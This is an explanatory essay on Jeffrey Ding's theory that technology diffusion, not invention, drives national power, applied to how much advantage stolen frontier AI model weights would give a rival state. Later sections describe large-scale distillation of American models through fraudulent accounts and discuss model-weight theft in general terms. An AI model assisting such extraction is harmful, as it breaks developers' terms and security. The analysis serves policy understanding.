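# Jeffrey Ding's diffusion thesis and the value of stolen AI model weights

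## Ding's theory of how technology makes countries powerful

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states. He argues that a country gains lasting power from a technology by spreading it through its whole economy, and that inventing it first matters less. His work bears on an AI security question, namely how long a rival state would benefit from copying the file that holds a leading AI model. Ding based his theory on the history of steam, machine tools and computers, so any conclusion about a stolen model is an inference from the theory.

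A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with that file, the code to run it and enough chips can use the model without its developer. A rival would most want the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses in most industries and leads to further inventions in them. The standard examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In a podcast interview, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he compared AI with electric vehicles to give a rough way of telling such a technology from one that is merely important. AI will change how carmakers design and build electric vehicles, but better electric vehicles do little for AI. He also noted that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider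 range of technical fields than patents citing biotechnology patents. He does not regard this as proof, and he recalls in his book that forecasters once had similar hopes for nanotechnology.

The other half of the theory is diffusion, which Ding defined for the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) as "the spread of a technology across a population of users". For a general-purpose technology, those users could come from every sector of the economy.

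Ding first set out the argument at length in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). The thesis grew into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Princeton University Press published in 2024. A shorter version, "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership", appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* the same year. The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations, according to Ding's publications page, *Research*.

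Ding uses "power" mainly to mean economic power. He focuses on it because, as he told Schneider in the interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a state can convert economic strength into military strength and prestige more easily than the other way round. He defines a great power as a country whose economy is both large and efficient. He wants to explain why one such country keeps up faster productivity growth than its rivals for decades and ends up ahead of them.

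### Two accounts of a technological revolution

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy made popular, according to a review of Ding's book published by the IMF (2024). In this theory, a breakthrough creates a new industry that grows very fast. The country that pioneers the industry dominates invention in it and collects monopoly profits while others are still learning to imitate. Those profits, and the exports that come with them, make the pioneer more powerful than its rivals. The usual examples are cotton textiles for Britain, chemicals for Germany and consumer electronics for Japan.

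Ding instead argues that a breakthrough in a general-purpose technology does little for productivity on its own. Firms in each industry have to invent things to go with it, reorganize their work and find people who understand it. That takes decades, and several countries can have the basic invention in the meantime. The country where the most industries make these changes soonest pulls ahead.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
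|---|---|---|
| When growth comes | Early, soon after the breakthrough | Late, after decades of adjustment |
| Where the edge lies | In monopolising invention | In adopting the technology widely |
| How widely growth spreads | A few new industries | Many industries, old ones included |
| Which institutions help | Elite research and close ties to the key industries | Schools, universities and technical associations that train many engineers |

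The table gives Ding predictions to check. If leading-sector theory is right about a country's rise, growth should come quickly and be concentrated in the famous industries.

Electricity is his favourite example of the delay. Inventors had a practical dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, by 1871. Factory owners at first just replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor, which still drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Electrification also had to wait for central generating stations and better steam turbines. Electricity did not clearly affect productivity until the 1920s, roughly five decades after the practical dynamo. Ding told Schneider that lags of four or five decades are common for technologies of this kind.

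### Ordinary engineers

Many things affect how fast a technology spreads, including finance, openness to trade and resistance from people whose skills it makes obsolete. Ding concentrates on skill infrastructure, his term for the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He writes that when the aim is wide adoption, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineering disciplines turn scattered know-how into standard methods, which let firms with no special talent adopt what only experts could handle before. Mechanical engineering did this for mechanisation, electrical engineering for electrification and computer science for the computer.

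The chemical industry shows the difference between the two kinds of strength. Before the First World War, German firms made about 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and the United States was sending its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. Germany had won by the measures of leading-sector theory. But Americans built up chemical engineering, a discipline that breaks production into steps common to many industries, such as evaporating, filtering and drying. Chemical engineers, unlike dye chemists, could therefore work in oil refining, paper or food. Two of the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book in *Asia Policy*, single out this contrast between Germany's star scientists and the American spread of basic chemical processes across many industries.

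The example illustrates the mechanism better than it explains America's rise. Chemical engineering was still a young discipline in 1914, and Ding gives mechanical engineers most of the credit in that period.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding tests the two theories on three episodes, one from each of the industrial revolutions that historians commonly count. For each episode, he asks when productivity rose, in which industries, and whether the winner led in inventing technology or in using it. He also checks two other explanations: that foreign threats push states to modernise, and that different types of capitalism suit different types of innovation.

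**Britain, 1780–1840.** Ding attributes the steep rise in Britain's total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) to cheap iron, machine-making and the factory system, which spread gradually through many trades. The more familiar explanation is cotton, whose output surged because of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But the rise in productivity began only decades after those inventions, according to the summary of Ding's chapter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024). Wellisz (2024), in the IMF's review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, also reports Ding's finding that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial output and income per head.

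Britain also had no clear lead in inventors, since France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the time. But the mechanics and machinists who installed and maintained the new machines had a higher average level of technical literacy in Britain. Ding gives some of the credit to mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures for working people. Most of these opened only from the 1820s, so they help explain the end of the period more than its beginning. The evidence on timing and breadth is the stronger part of Ding's case.

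Between 1870 and 1914, the American economy overtook Britain's in efficiency as well as size, even though the United States did not lead the world in science. Ding considers interchangeable manufacture the decisive technology. This meant making parts so exactly that any one fits any product of the same model. It depended on machine tools and spread from one trade to the next, including trades such as sewing machines and bicycles. The land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with land to teach practical subjects, trained mechanical engineers all over the country, not only at a few elite schools.

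Ding's account depends heavily on the choice of technology. Electricity is the best-known general-purpose technology of the period, but its main effect on productivity came after a lag of five decades, when the United States had already passed Britain. Ding therefore needs an older technology that was maturing at the right time, and interchangeable manufacture fits. Someone trying to apply the theory in advance in 1870 would have had to pick interchangeable manufacture over steel, chemicals, electricity and the internal combustion engine.

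**Japan, 1960–2000.** This case is the most useful of the three for telling the theories apart, because the expected change of leadership never came. By the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. Ding cites a late-1980s poll in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Japanese productivity did rise from about 30 percent of the American level to between 85 and 95 percent, depending on which of Ding's measures one uses, but it stalled in the 1990s.

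His explanation is that the United States made more use of computers, even though Japan made the electronics. The gap in computerisation between the two widened during the 1990s and was widest in services, where Japan's economy was already weak. The gap stemmed from a shortage of software engineers in Japan. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally and built up centres of excellence at selected universities, while American universities set their own courses and created many computer science degrees. Japan's restrictive immigration rules also kept out foreign programmers, whom American firms hired freely.

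Ding grants in the interview with Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the old theory than for the new one. It shows that leadership in the fashionable industries was not enough. It is plausible that slow computerisation held Japan back, but the recent collapse of a huge property and share bubble was another reason for growth to stop.

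### A wider sample

The book has only three case studies, but it adds a statistical chapter that covers a broader set of countries, beyond the great powers. The chapter compares these countries' capacity to train software engineers with how far they computerised. Wei and Solingen, two of the roundtable's reviewers, think the case studies establish the mechanism and the statistical chapter tests whether it holds elsewhere. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, thinks the book's quantitative evidence supports the thesis.

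The chapter can support only the theory's claim that skills lead to adoption. Most countries in any such sample were never candidates for economic leadership, so a correlation among them cannot show that adoption decides which of two great powers comes out ahead. The evidence for that claim has to come from the three historical case studies.

### What the reviewers dispute

Ding has few cases partly because there have been few industrial revolutions. If there have been only three, he has studied them all and can't be accused of leaving out inconvenient ones, though his thesis still has a section on selection bias. But with only three cases, his argument depends heavily on how each is interpreted, especially the case of Japan.

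In his contribution to the roundtable, the political scientist David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, whatever it did with computers, because it had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times America's income per head to match its total output. He adds that Japanese governments avoided economic reforms for decades, which he considers more important than any difference in diffusion. Ding replies that population is the wrong measure because great-power status, as he defines it, combines size with efficiency, and that Japan was a real challenger by that standard. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of America's and its total output 71 percent. China's total output today is around 65 percent of America's. Ding's reply answers the objection about size well but leaves the point about reform mostly unanswered.

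A harder problem, raised by Wei and Solingen, is that countries which win early monopolies may also be the most likely to spread a technology widely. If so, the two theories would usually predict the same winner, though for different reasons. Wei and Solingen accept Japan as a counterexample, since it had the early lead but did not achieve wide diffusion. But the United States of the 1990s did more than adopt technology. American companies wrote the operating systems and designed the processors that the rest of the world bought, and Ding's thesis has a section on "Wintelism", the idea that control of the Windows and Intel standards was itself a form of leadership in a leading sector. The United States before 1914 is a clearer example of a country that was behind in science but ahead in using technology.

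Wei and Solingen also want to know which institutions count as good skill infrastructure before the outcome is known. Otherwise a scholar can credit whatever schools exist in a country where a technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify the precise arrangements. He says they have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, but all served to broaden engineering knowledge and make it systematic. This is a fair description of the history, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because a function is much harder to observe in advance than an institution. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better and leaves the question to further research.

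Drezner similarly argues that unless analysts can identify a general-purpose technology early, the theory explains the past but is of limited use for the present. Ding has a better answer to this objection. He cites work by the economist Sergio Petralia, who measures how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patent that use its vocabulary. Such methods are imprecise, but analysts can use them without waiting fifty years for productivity figures. Drezner also objects that politicians will not plan for benefits that are decades away, and that the book has little on who wins and loses from adoption. Ding agrees that the politics need study. He notes that the gains from training more engineers are spread across the public, while support for a favoured industry benefits a small, concentrated group. He regards acting on his findings as the politicians' job.

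In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might break the pattern by replacing workers quickly and driving its own spread. This resembles the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities leap within months or a few years. Ding told EIG that this is a reasonable conjecture, but he still expects AI to take decades to spread, because people will have to deploy and monitor the systems and reorganise their work around them.

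### What the theory takes for granted about invention

Ding agreed when his interviewer at EIG said that research spending and patents were "still important", but he claims that these measures of invention predict long-run productivity growth less well than signs of adoption do, such as the number of books published about a technology. He cites the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national output, but its planned economy could not get the results into ordinary use.

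The interviewer also summed up the theory's first requirement as being "close to the bleeding edge" of a general-purpose technology, and Ding didn't object. Without access to the technology, a country has nothing to diffuse, even if its engineering schools are excellent. The rivals in Ding's cases had access. France had inventors to match Britain's, the United States could send students to Germany, and Japan built its own computers.

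Ding argues that access to general-purpose technologies is widespread because fields like electricity and AI are too broad for any single country to have all the leading firms. Even the most advanced economies, he says, get most of their productivity advances from abroad. He therefore thinks American policymakers worry too much about AI secrets leaking to China, which he considers weaker at adopting technology than at inventing it. The theory is most open to challenge on this assumption of widespread access, because its three historical cases compare countries that could all get the technology and differed in what they did with it. In none of them did one great power keep a general-purpose technology from the others for long.

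## Ding's view that China adopts technology less well than it invents it

Comparisons of American and Chinese technology usually rely on research spending, scientific papers and patents, and by those measures China has nearly caught up. Ding thinks these measures make China look stronger than it is, because a country can produce a lot of new technology and still be slow to use it. He calls this a diffusion deficit. He set out the evidence in the article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024, first published in 2023). He also summarised it in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023).

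### Sorting the indicators

Ding used the Global Innovation Index, in which the UN's intellectual property agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into measures of invention and measures of adoption. The invention measures included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while the adoption measures included how closely businesses and universities work together. He averaged each country's world ranks in each group, so a lower number is better.

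| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Adoption | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China and the United States rank almost level at invention but about twenty places apart at adoption. The United States also ranks worse at adoption than at invention, so part of China's drop probably comes from the choice of indicators, but China's drop is more than twice as large. Average ranks don't show how large the underlying gap is, since countries twenty places apart could be nearly alike or very different.

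China also ranked 83rd in a 2017 index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. Ding told The Wire China that he thinks famous successes such as high-speed rail and mobile payments give a misleading picture of how well China adopts technology. He explained that the government can order a railway and absorb the loss, and that a payment app costs its users very little and spreads quickly where credit cards were never common. But a firm buys expensive industrial software only if it can afford it and expects to profit from it.

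He also gave a simpler explanation in that interview, that richer countries adopt new technology faster than poorer ones. If low income causes China's deficit, the deficit should shrink as the country grows richer, but a deficit caused by weak institutions could last. Ding thinks China has an institutional problem as well. He told the commission that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its national output on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. The Chinese government has also met its research targets more consistently than its education targets.

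Ding compares China to the Soviet Union, which analysts overrated because they judged it by figures such as its research spending. In the interview with EIG, he gave the example of satellites. The Soviets launched the first one, but the United States built the stronger economy around them. Soviet planners could make factories hit production targets, but smaller firms had little reason of their own to adopt new technology.

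The comparison is more useful as a warning about statistics than as a description of China, where firms compete hard with one another. Ding told The Wire China that Beijing has gradually left more of its science and technology policy to provincial and local governments. He considers this an advantage when a technology keeps changing, but he worries that the central government has recently become more active in managing technology companies.

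Ding's argument is about long-run economic growth. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it has less bearing on the other ways AI could affect national security.

### Universities, joint papers and cloud computing

In June 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. As Ding described it to EIG, they looked at 26 Chinese language models and concluded that China was still a fast follower. They blamed a shortage of good Chinese-language text, American limits on chip exports, and censorship rules that made it harder to release a model whose answers nobody can fully predict.

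That essay was more about invention than adoption, and its picture of Chinese laboratories is out of date. By December 2024 Ding thought the data problem had faded, because Chinese laboratories were training on English text too. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up or even pulled ahead, especially among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download. None of this refutes Ding's claim of a diffusion deficit, because the deficit grows if Chinese laboratories improve while Chinese firms adopt AI no faster.

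Ding's best-known figure on AI adoption is a count of universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020–21, he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He deliberately chose a low threshold to see how many universities beyond elite ones such as Tsinghua and Peking could train an average AI engineer.

This is an odd measure for the argument, because publishing at a top conference is research, which Ding elsewhere treats as a sign of invention. A provincial college could teach students to adapt an existing model to a factory's needs without employing anyone who publishes. The count also ignores how many students each university trains. It is at least five years old and predates ChatGPT. China had approved a university major in AI only in 2018, too recently to have produced many graduates by the time of the count. The figure is good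 evidence that American AI research was spread across more universities, but only indirect evidence about the supply of ordinary engineers.

Ding also compares AI papers written jointly by people in industry and universities. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many as China. This is a closer measure of diffusion, because ideas have to move between industry and universities for a technology to spread. But it measures contact among researchers, so it is weak evidence of whether a maker of machine parts can find someone to install a model. In his essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding adds that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that a Chinese ministry put the country's shortage of AI workers at 5 million.

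Firms' use of cloud computing comes closest to measuring adoption itself. Cloud computing means renting computing power and software over the internet, and many firms get their AI this way. In 2018 American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding partly blames Chinese policy. Censorship and rules on where firms may store data make it hard for small businesses to use foreign services, and large state-owned companies hesitate to hand their data to outsiders.

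Those figures are old, but the weakness seems to have lasted. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still describes Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low. That may matter less now, because a firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without a cloud provider. Many Chinese organisations tried something close to this in 2025.

### Ding's view since DeepSeek

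DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory whose open-weight models set off a rush of adoption in China in early 2025. Hospitals, state-owned companies and local governments announced that they were using the models, and a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. Ding nevertheless maintained in March, on CSIS's podcast *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), that the United States was better placed to spread AI across its economy. In April he was more guarded and told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was "too early to tell" how well China would adopt AI at scale.

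By July, Ding had looked at what the early adopters had bought. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he translated an article by the Chinese outlet Leiphone on the "all-in-one machine", a computer that comes with DeepSeek installed. The reporter asked vendors about repeat customers and found almost none. One leading vendor had a repeat order from a research institute for two machines. Inquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

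Some of the reasons were technical. Fitting a machine to a customer's needs could take months, the machines in large hospitals might not serve enough people at once, and small hospitals had outdated computer systems. Another reason, Ding thinks, was that many state-owned companies and local governments mainly wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. He also sees a wider reluctance in China to pay for software, which he traces partly to the piracy of the 2000s.

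The article is good evidence that announcements overstate adoption. It is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because it covers one product over a few months and relies largely on the people who sell it. A company whose staff use DeepSeek through an app would not show up in their sales.

Ding sounded more confident in an interview with the bank UBS in June 2026. He said that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China came out ahead. He agreed that China has exceptional laboratories and universities, but he thinks technology spreads poorly from them to small and medium-sized businesses around the country. He noted that Chinese laboratories invest far less than American ones. Scarce chips and less money explain some of the gap, but he thinks the main reason may be that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models.

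However, willingness to pay is a doubtful measure of how much AI is used in a country where good models are free to download. A Chinese manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has adopted AI without adding to any laboratory's subscription revenue. Weak sales do help explain why Chinese laboratories have less to invest.

Ding does not think the American lead is safe. In the same interview, he said he worries most about the combination of restrictions on foreign students and reduced support for higher education, because openness to foreign programmers was one of America's advantages over Japan.

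### The case for China as an adopter

The Harvard scholars Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire agree with Ding that adoption matters more than having the best model, but they are much more impressed than he is by China's ability to achieve adoption. Chen described their argument in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. In August 2025 China's cabinet issued a plan called "AI+" to spread the use of AI across the economy. In December eight ministries set targets for manufacturing, down to single production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. Local governments pass these aims on, state investors fund firms that apply AI, and big manufacturers agree to take the first robots.

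This seriously challenges Ding's view, because it describes institutions built for adoption, while he portrays a state preoccupied with breakthroughs. Kyle Chan similarly told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than on a single race to build the most advanced system. But setting a target doesn't ensure useful adoption, and officials may buy products like the DeepSeek machines just to be seen adopting technology. Chen is also cautious about humanoid robots, one of the most heavily promoted parts of the plan. Several Chinese makers have built more than 1,000 each, but he thinks the robots still need better models and more dexterous hands.

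Ordinary factory robots are a stronger example. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China has over four times as many people of working age, so it has roughly a sixth more robots per working-age person, which is still remarkable for a much poorer country. Part of Ding's case is also out of date, because in 2023 he cited sources from 2019 and 2020 when he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. Many factory robots contain little AI, but how widely China uses them suggests that its manufacturers will buy new equipment when it is profitable.

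More recently, an American think tank surveyed 1,181 Chinese and American firms. In *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, published in a newsletter on Chinese technology, Zhou (2026) took the result as a sign of Chinese strength in physical AI. A sample of that size could be informative, but that depends largely on how the researchers chose the firms and what they counted as using AI.

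China's open-weight models are better evidence of invention than of adoption, because anyone can use them, though they are often cited as further proof that China is good at adoption. Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and on Ding's theory the productivity gain goes to the economy where the user is. CSIS points out that America's apparent success at adopting AI is therefore partly due to Chinese models. The models can also help Chinese industry. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the USCC, the commission that heard Ding in 2023, argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that China's manufacturing and its open models strengthen each other.

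### Counting users

Surveys of AI use should settle the matter, but they disagree. CSIS compares three:

| Survey | Who uses AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age | 15.4% | 26.3% |

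Even in the first survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in "fully implementing" AI. The Microsoft figures imply that China has 2.6 times as many AI users as the United States, but only because it has more people. The share of people who use AI matters more for productivity than the number of users.

Ding told UBS that he would disregard surveys in which firms report "using AI", because respondents interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. American data support his view. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports, from Census Bureau data, that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reported that the Census figure was still between 17 and 20 percent in the months to May 2026. But NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*,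 which surveyed senior executives around the turn of the year, found that 78 percent of American firms were using it. Since two surveys of one country can differ by 60 percentage points, an 18-point gap between China and the United States in a single survey is weak evidence for either side.

Ding would rather track job advertisements for AI engineers and the number of tokens each industry consumes. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that models read and produce. Token counts at least measure actual use, though they don't show whether that use is a redesigned production line or an employee's idle chat. *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, covers a Chinese report that used an average of 1 billion tokens a day as the threshold for "beginner-level" adoption. Comparable figures for firms in both countries would be more useful than another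 opinion survey, but Ding says that firm-level data are hard to get.

Experts remain divided on how well China adopts AI. *China's drive toward self-reliance*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes local adoption of language models as high. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics is more sceptical. He discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* in October 2026. He referred to Ding's newsletter on DeepSeek, so his view is not wholly independent of Ding's. It is also milder than Ding's, since it allows that China may still be ahead in adoption.

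Almost half of 205 Chinese executives surveyed said that returns on AI were below expectations, Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reported in September. Two months later, however, Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026) reported that 57 percent of firms in another survey would put new budgets into AI. Ding's theory predicts this kind of disappointment in the early years of a general-purpose technology in any country. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he acknowledges that light use is not unique to China, citing a 2024 survey in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

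The measures are easier to reconcile when they aren't reduced to a single national score. China adopts technology well where the state or a large manufacturer pays for the equipment, and where consumer apps cost almost nothing. The United States leads in cloud computing, in paid business software and, by Microsoft's figures, in the share of people who use AI. This resembles Japan in the 1980s, which had excellent factories but was slow to computerise services, a parallel Ding himself drew in the EIG interview.

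On this evidence, China probably does lag in adopting technology in offices and services, but by less than the 2020 rankings suggested, and cheap open-weight models could narrow the gap further. Productivity figures cannot yet confirm this lag. Growth in China's total factor productivity fell from 2.8 percent in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after, but that was before language models came into use, and productivity growth slowed in other countries too.

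## Why the theory suggests that stolen weights bring little lasting advantage

If China is slower to use AI than to invent it, a better model should do less for its economy than the model's test scores suggest. Ding made a related argument in December 2024, though he was discussing export controls on chips, not security at AI companies. He told EIG that the United States seemed to be building a "Fortress America" to stop its "crown jewels" from leaking out, and that it would do better to "run faster" by adopting AI more widely.

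Ding (2024) had made much the same argument that August in *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He criticised the US government for denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced fields and for restricting exports of high-end chips. He wrote that no country can monopolise a foundational technology, so cutting China off from AI will be "unfeasible". His claim is about AI as a field, but a company may still manage to keep one particular model to itself for a year.

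Ding came closest to discussing theft in May 2026, when he responded to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted tighter chip controls and an end to Chinese copying of American models' abilities. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding rejected the assumption that China will win at using AI if its models come close to American ones. This is relevant to theft because a stolen model would also bring China level with American models. None of these pieces discusses stolen weights, so applying the theory to them is an inference, and Ding might not accept every step.

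Ding does support protecting some technologies. He told EIG that the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" approach, which guards a few sensitive technologies closely and leaves other trade open, was "really useful". Model weights could be among those technologies. He objects to chip controls mostly because of their side effects. The controls may push China to build its own advanced chips, which matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to change national power. He also thinks that controls that did hold back China's economy could make the country more dangerous, because a rising power may become more aggressive when its growth stalls.

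### What the thief gets

A weights file contains a finished model but doesn't show how it was trained. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he says he wrote hastily, that the file reveals the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and not much else. The thief doesn't get the training data or the methods that the developer will use for the next model.

According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), improvements in those methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory using two-year-old methods would need eight times as much computing power as an up-to-date one to train an equally good model.

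In practice a thief may get methods as well as weights, and a competent intelligence service would go after both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee adds that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might give away secrets when questioned, and that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. Methods are also harder to guard. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally disclose it in conversation.

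The thief can train the stolen model further, but each improvement depends on the thief's own researchers and chips. A country with enough of both would soon have built a similar model without the theft.

Banerjee doubts that stealing the weights would be profitable. A state such as Russia could not sell access to the model more cheaply than OpenAI, because it lacks the chips and the scale. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but it has less reason to if free models are only a couple of months behind.

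### How quickly the copy ages

Chinese models have trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In April 2026, Chan estimated the gap at "several months or more". Anthropic gave a similar estimate and called it uncertain.

Suppose China steals a model on the day of its release, would otherwise have had an equally good one seven months later, and needs two months to get the stolen model running and into users' hands. China then has five months with a better model than it could have built. It never gets ahead of the United States, where people have been using the same model since its release. If putting the model to use took seven months, China would gain nothing.

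The two months are an assumption, and Ding would probably consider them far too short for a whole economy. In ChinAI he describes an experiment in which OpenAI built a software product without any hand-written code. For a time the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Their jobs also changed from writing code to setting up the conditions in which AI agents could write it and checking the results. He argues that if three specialists at a leading AI company had to make these adjustments, an economy or an army will need much longer to adapt.

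However, once a firm has reorganised around one model, it can often switch quickly to a better one, whether its supplier built or stole it. Slow diffusion therefore gives little reason to think that China would get no benefit from the five months, but more reason to think that they would make little difference to long-run growth. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding calls the competition a marathon of adoption and not a sprint to one decisive invention. If adoption takes twenty years, five months is about 2 percent of that time.

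### Getting similar models without theft

A state can avoid the risks of theft by using open-weight models if they are nearly as good as the models it would steal. Stanford HAI found that users around the world had widely adopted Chinese open-weight models by late 2025. Chinese laboratories have since come close to the frontier in some sensitive skills. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities.

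Free substitutes may become scarcer, though. RANE, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials have discussed export limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are already moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. Chinese firms could still use those models at home, but a state with no leading laboratory of its own would lose more, so stolen weights would be worth more to it.

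Distillation is another way to catch up. A laboratory puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally had a narrower meaning, which was training a weaker model to match the probabilities that a stronger one gave to different outputs. Customers who pay for access over the internet usually see only the finished text. Stolen weights would be useful for distillation too, because a thief could calculate all the probabilities and the developer could not cut off access.

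In 2026 American companies accused Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence in February. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic found over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of them. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

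In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of how they develop AI. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Moonshot claimed that the model was on par with leading Western ones such as Claude Fable 5, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

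The advisory is not fully reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. It also gives little basis for judging how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

Others are more cautious about the importance of distillation. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to the frontier with far less computing power. Ding lists Chinese dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. In a footnote to ChinAI, he also remarks that Anthropic, which had reached a $1.5 billion settlement over accusations of pirating books, may not be the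 right company to complain, but he offers no evidence about how much the technique helps.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. LawAI argues that distillation isn't "model theft" because the distiller never downloads the weights or the source code. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* also objects to the phrase "distillation attacks", because it could discredit an ordinary technique that researchers and businesses need. The White House seems to accept some of this. According to a Chinese account from Fudan University, its distillation memo treats legitimate distillation as essential to the field. The main objection to the Chinese campaigns is that they relied on false accounts and broke the terms of use.

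As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the six firms of misusing access to American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, but not of taking the weights. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a government that had stolen a model would want to hide it. As Banerjee notes, discovery would harm it diplomatically.

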